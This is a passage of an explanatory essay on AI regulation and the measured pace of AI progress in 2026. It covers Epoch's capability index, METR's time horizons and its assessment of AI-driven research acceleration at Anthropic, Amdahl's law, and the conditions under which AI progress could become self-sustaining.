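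Perplexity would make a poor legal limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity also measures only how well a model predicts text, and a model can become much better at programming through practice without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI has proposed the limit as an industry standard rather than a law, and there is nobody to enforce it.

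### Could a speed limit backfire?

Many critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that protect it from competitors. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, accused it in 2025 of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes its industry's rules for its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in comments carried by Freedom Bunker that only large developers can afford the lawyers such rules would require. In October 2026, a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress added to the suspicion.

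Amodei's law would apply only to frontier developers, so most small companies would be exempt. But a start-up would face the cost when it was about to challenge the leaders, which is when they would benefit most from protection. The objection is strongest against compulsory audits and tests, whose costs weigh more on a smaller company, and weaker against capability thresholds, which would hold back the leader first and let other developers catch up. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, whereas a company seeking protection would more likely prefer one set of national rules that it had helped to write.

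Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The Fable order makes this a serious concern. Anthropic says the government gave it only spoken evidence of the jailbreak, and Kessler confirmed that no other department had to approve the letter. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models but wants Congress to define a fair and open procedure for using it. Such a procedure would make arbitrary orders harder to issue, though officials could still misjudge the risk.

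Officials may also regulate too early. The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?* argued in January 2025 that governments should often wait, because new rules may address the wrong problem and waiting keeps other choices open. Barnett also wants to keep choices open but reaches the opposite conclusion. They disagree about which mistakes are easier to reverse. Congress can repeal a bad law, although this often takes decades, but nobody can take back a dangerous model once others have copied it. That is a good argument for early measures that impose little burden, such as tracking chips, but a less persuasive one for strict limits on capability, which could delay useful medicines if officials set them too low.

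Foreign rivals are the hardest problem for regulators. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounts that Trump rejected calls to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. So neither government seems ready to adopt a limit that would bind both countries.

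The United States could limit the pace of its own AI development for a while without China doing the same. If a 90-day wait lengthened each 120-day cycle by 45 days, American developers would advance at about 73% of their former pace. Chinese developers who started six months behind and kept up that former pace would catch up after about 22 months. They would need more than three and a half years if they started a year behind. Amodei wants tighter chip controls and limits on China's use of foreign data centres alongside the wait, because American developers would keep their lead for longer if Chinese developers also slowed down.

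## Has the measured pace slowed, and would AI-run research weaken the pressures?

In 2026 the Pentagon excluded one frontier developer, an export order led the same developer to switch off two models, and two developers held back training. If any of these events slowed AI, the best systems should have improved more slowly than before. Researchers track improvement mainly with two measures, and neither is precise enough to detect a delay of a few weeks.

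### How do researchers measure AI's pace?

A single test of AI is useful only for a short time. Early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right, and at either extreme the test cannot separate a good model from a slightly better one. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model with capability C gets this share of a test right:

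1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

D is the test's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

By Epoch's figures, which use arbitrary units, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, scored 167. The gain of 17 points over GPT-5 in 13 months is about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 points a year that Epoch calculates for the period since September 2024.

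METR's time horizon is the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time. METR measures length by how long skilled people take to do the same tasks, which are mostly in software. A two-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019.

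METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so the time horizon is of little use for judging the pace of progress in the second half of 2026.

The index shows no slowdown up to September. By then the Pentagon dispute was half a year old and the export order had ended. But Astra was released only six days after OpenAI resumed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, so its score cannot show the effect of that interruption. Progress might also have been faster without the disputes, which a trend line cannot rule out.

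### Would a six-week stop be visible?

At 15 index points a year, a developer that stopped all work for six weeks would lose

15 × 6/52 ≈ 1.7 points

The loss is small. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loss is smaller than the gain from two such routine updates. Epoch's recalculations have changed one OpenAI model's score by 0.4 points between editions of its table.

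A six-week stop would reduce a year's progress by about 12%, which is less than the uncertainty in estimates of growth rates. When METR estimated how much Anthropic had sped up, the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was 21% below its best estimate and the upper end was 47% above it. Estimates of time horizons are even less precise. If horizons double every four months, losing six weeks would make a model's horizon about 21% shorter than it would have been, but METR's first interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than twenty hours.

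The delay probably set Anthropic back by less than 1.7 points, because smaller-scale research continued. It also came too late to affect any score published in 2026, because the model will be finished months after pretraining begins. Even after that, the delay may not lower the best score on the index, which belongs to whichever developer is ahead. If a rival released a better model on time, the best score would stay on trend and only Anthropic's position would change.

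A noticeable slowdown could also have a technical cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, considers whether the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that developers could not continue for much longer. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would have made horizons about ten times as long as the older trend of doubling every seven months, and growth would then return to that older trend. If this happened in 2027, it would coincide with Anthropic's delayed model and a new Congress, and people would be tempted to attribute the slowdown to one of them.

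### What did METR find inside Anthropic?

Outsiders normally see a model only when a company releases it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on data about models that Anthropic had not released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent over eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. Its staff held about 15 interviews and examined test scores, training compute, staff numbers and Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

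METR found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

The confidence interval leaves out uncertainty about the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the acceleration never happened, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

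The result depends partly on unreleased models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training finished between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 Anthropic had estimated in its technical document for the Haiku 5.5 model because METR's includes newer models. So Anthropic was still accelerating in autumn 2026, after fighting the Pentagon in two courts that year. The study ended on 29 October, before the delay to pretraining.

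METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thinks other causes mattered a good deal in late 2025.

The main doubt about the finding is how far it applies beyond tests. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speed-up may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work, such as deciding which product to build, may have been slower. Infobae adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look impressive by comparison.

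Because of Anthropic's redactions, nobody outside the two organisations can check much of this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. If he is right, competitors could copy at least some of the causes and may speed up too.

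### Is AI responsible for the speed-up?

As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. In its document for Opus 5.5 that month, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's conclusion is close to Anthropic's, although it seems to contradict it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of a doubling.

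METR's staff are more concerned than Anthropic about what this means. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agree that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but they find it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. That threshold is near a doubling, and the estimates are too rough to show whether the models crossed it.

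Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of its best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast.

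METR has good reason for caution, having found in 2025 that programmers who believed AI was speeding them up were working more slowly. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was that AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result.

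A better experiment has become hard to run. In February METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to join a new trial because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate AI's usefulness.

Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research compute used by its internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and it may still be small. The figure measures how much compute goes to automated research, not what the research produces, although a company probably wouldn't increase that compute so fast if it saw no benefit. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

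Tests of AI on actual research give mixed results. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

AI did much worse in METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made 82 improvements, cutting the training time 33-fold. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for roughly a 4% gain, but the models made only small contributions. The test was hard because the easy improvements had already been found, but researchers at frontier developers face a similar problem after years of optimising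 their training methods.

The results fit METR's interviews with Anthropic's staff, who said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR saw some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

### Why would a tenfold gain not make progress ten times faster?

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program helps only as much as that part's share of the running time allows. If p is the share of the time that a part takes, and it becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

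1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in a research project ten times faster. That work now takes 8% of the project's original time, and the remaining 20% takes as long as before. The whole project takes 28% of its original time, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. The table shows how the overall speedup depends on the share of work that AI doesn't speed up.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
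|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Amdahl's law offers one way to reconcile the employees' answers with METR's estimate. If some work had taken up about 55% of the company's time and AI really made it 12 times faster, the company's overall pace would double. The rest of the time might go to waiting for training runs to finish, or to meetings to agree on what to try next.

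The formula also shows that extending AI to more of the work can matter more than making it faster. If AI already speeds up 80% of a project tenfold, another tenfold gain on the same tasks raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 times to 4.8 times. Extending the original tenfold gain to 95% of the project instead raises it to 6.9 times.

Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work, but researchers with cheap assistants can change that mix. For example, they might analyse old results more thoroughly and so need fewer new experiments.

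### Does faster research still need chips and money?

Researchers at Forethought argued in 2025 that AI could accelerate its own development even if the number of chips stopped growing. Better algorithms let the same chips train more models of a given quality, so researchers could run more experiments. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully, try ideas on small models first and abandon failing runs early. They accepted that limited computing power might slow this process but doubted that it would prevent it.

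Experiments already use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. They also cite an inconclusive attempt to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

Small experiments may be a poor substitute, because many past improvements in training methods worked best on large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

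capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. If AI development resembles this case, a developer with a million automated researchers and no new chips would soon stop making progress.

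But they also consider another explanation, which is that developers expected more chips each year and so had little reason to look for methods that worked without them. If chips became scarce, researchers might find different improvements, as DeepSeek's engineers did when American export controls limited the chips they could buy.

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues then ask when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

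r × x × 6.5 > 1

- r is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- x is the proportional increase in research productivity from one extra point on the ECI.
- 6.5 is the number of index points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

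The condition holds if x is more than about 0.15. Each extra index point then makes research over about 15% more productive, which is enough to produce the next point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point has so far raised productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and over that range Anthropic's staff went from no clear benefit to reporting a fourfold increase in productivity. A 9% gain compounded over 16 points is about fourfold. A 15% gain per point would have raised productivity more than ninefold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from employees' own estimates and their labour is only one part of research.

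Their conclusion that AI has not reached this point depends heavily on r. One of the estimates they list is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% they calculate. But OpenAI's rapid increase in computing for automated research suggests that inputs are now more than tripling, which would lower r and raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect x to keep rising, since better models help researchers more.

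METR's doubling does not mean that progress has become self-sustaining. Anthropic's computing power was still growing during the period, though no faster than before. Even if AI doubled the pace of progress, the company could still need more chips every year.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that assessment because its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information. Even if the assessment is right, a bottleneck could still slow progress considerably without preventing it.

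### Which pressures would weaken, and which would matter more?

Automation would weaken the limits that come from people more than the others. The few researchers who can improve the best models can slow a developer by refusing to work for it, but they would lose much of that power if AI could do most of their jobs. Legislators would also have less time to act. If developers moved twice as fast, they would make two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in the year it took to pass a bill.

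Rules about release would also become somewhat less effective. Anthropic's most capable models sped up its research while they were still unreleased, so a ban on selling a model would not stop its developer from using it to do research faster. A government that wanted to slow the next model would need to regulate what developers do internally, for example by requiring them to wait before using a new model for research.

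Chip supply would become more important. In the Amdahl example, suppose the 20% of work that AI cannot speed up consists of running experiments. Once everything else is ten times faster, experiments take up 71% of the shortened project (0.20/0.28). A chip shortage that made experiments take 10% longer would lengthen the original project by 2% and the accelerated one by about 7%. Automated researchers also run on chips, so they would compete with experiments and paying customers for the same machines.

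Faster research might not bring in the money to pay for those chips. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, useful for improving algorithms, from the broad capabilities that make AI valuable across the economy. Narrow capabilities could improve quickly while broad ones lagged, because an algorithm's speed is easier to check automatically than a business plan's soundness. A developer might then have much better research tools but little more revenue, and would need investors' money to keep buying chips. If broad capabilities also improved, revenue from customers could pay for the expansion.

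Local opposition to data centres would then also matter more. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to at least 20 American projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and they think political barriers could stop an acceleration even if it were technically self-sustaining. This assumes that progress would still require large numbers of chips. If automated researchers found ways to train frontier models on a few hundred chips, refusing permission for a large data centre would do little to slow progress.
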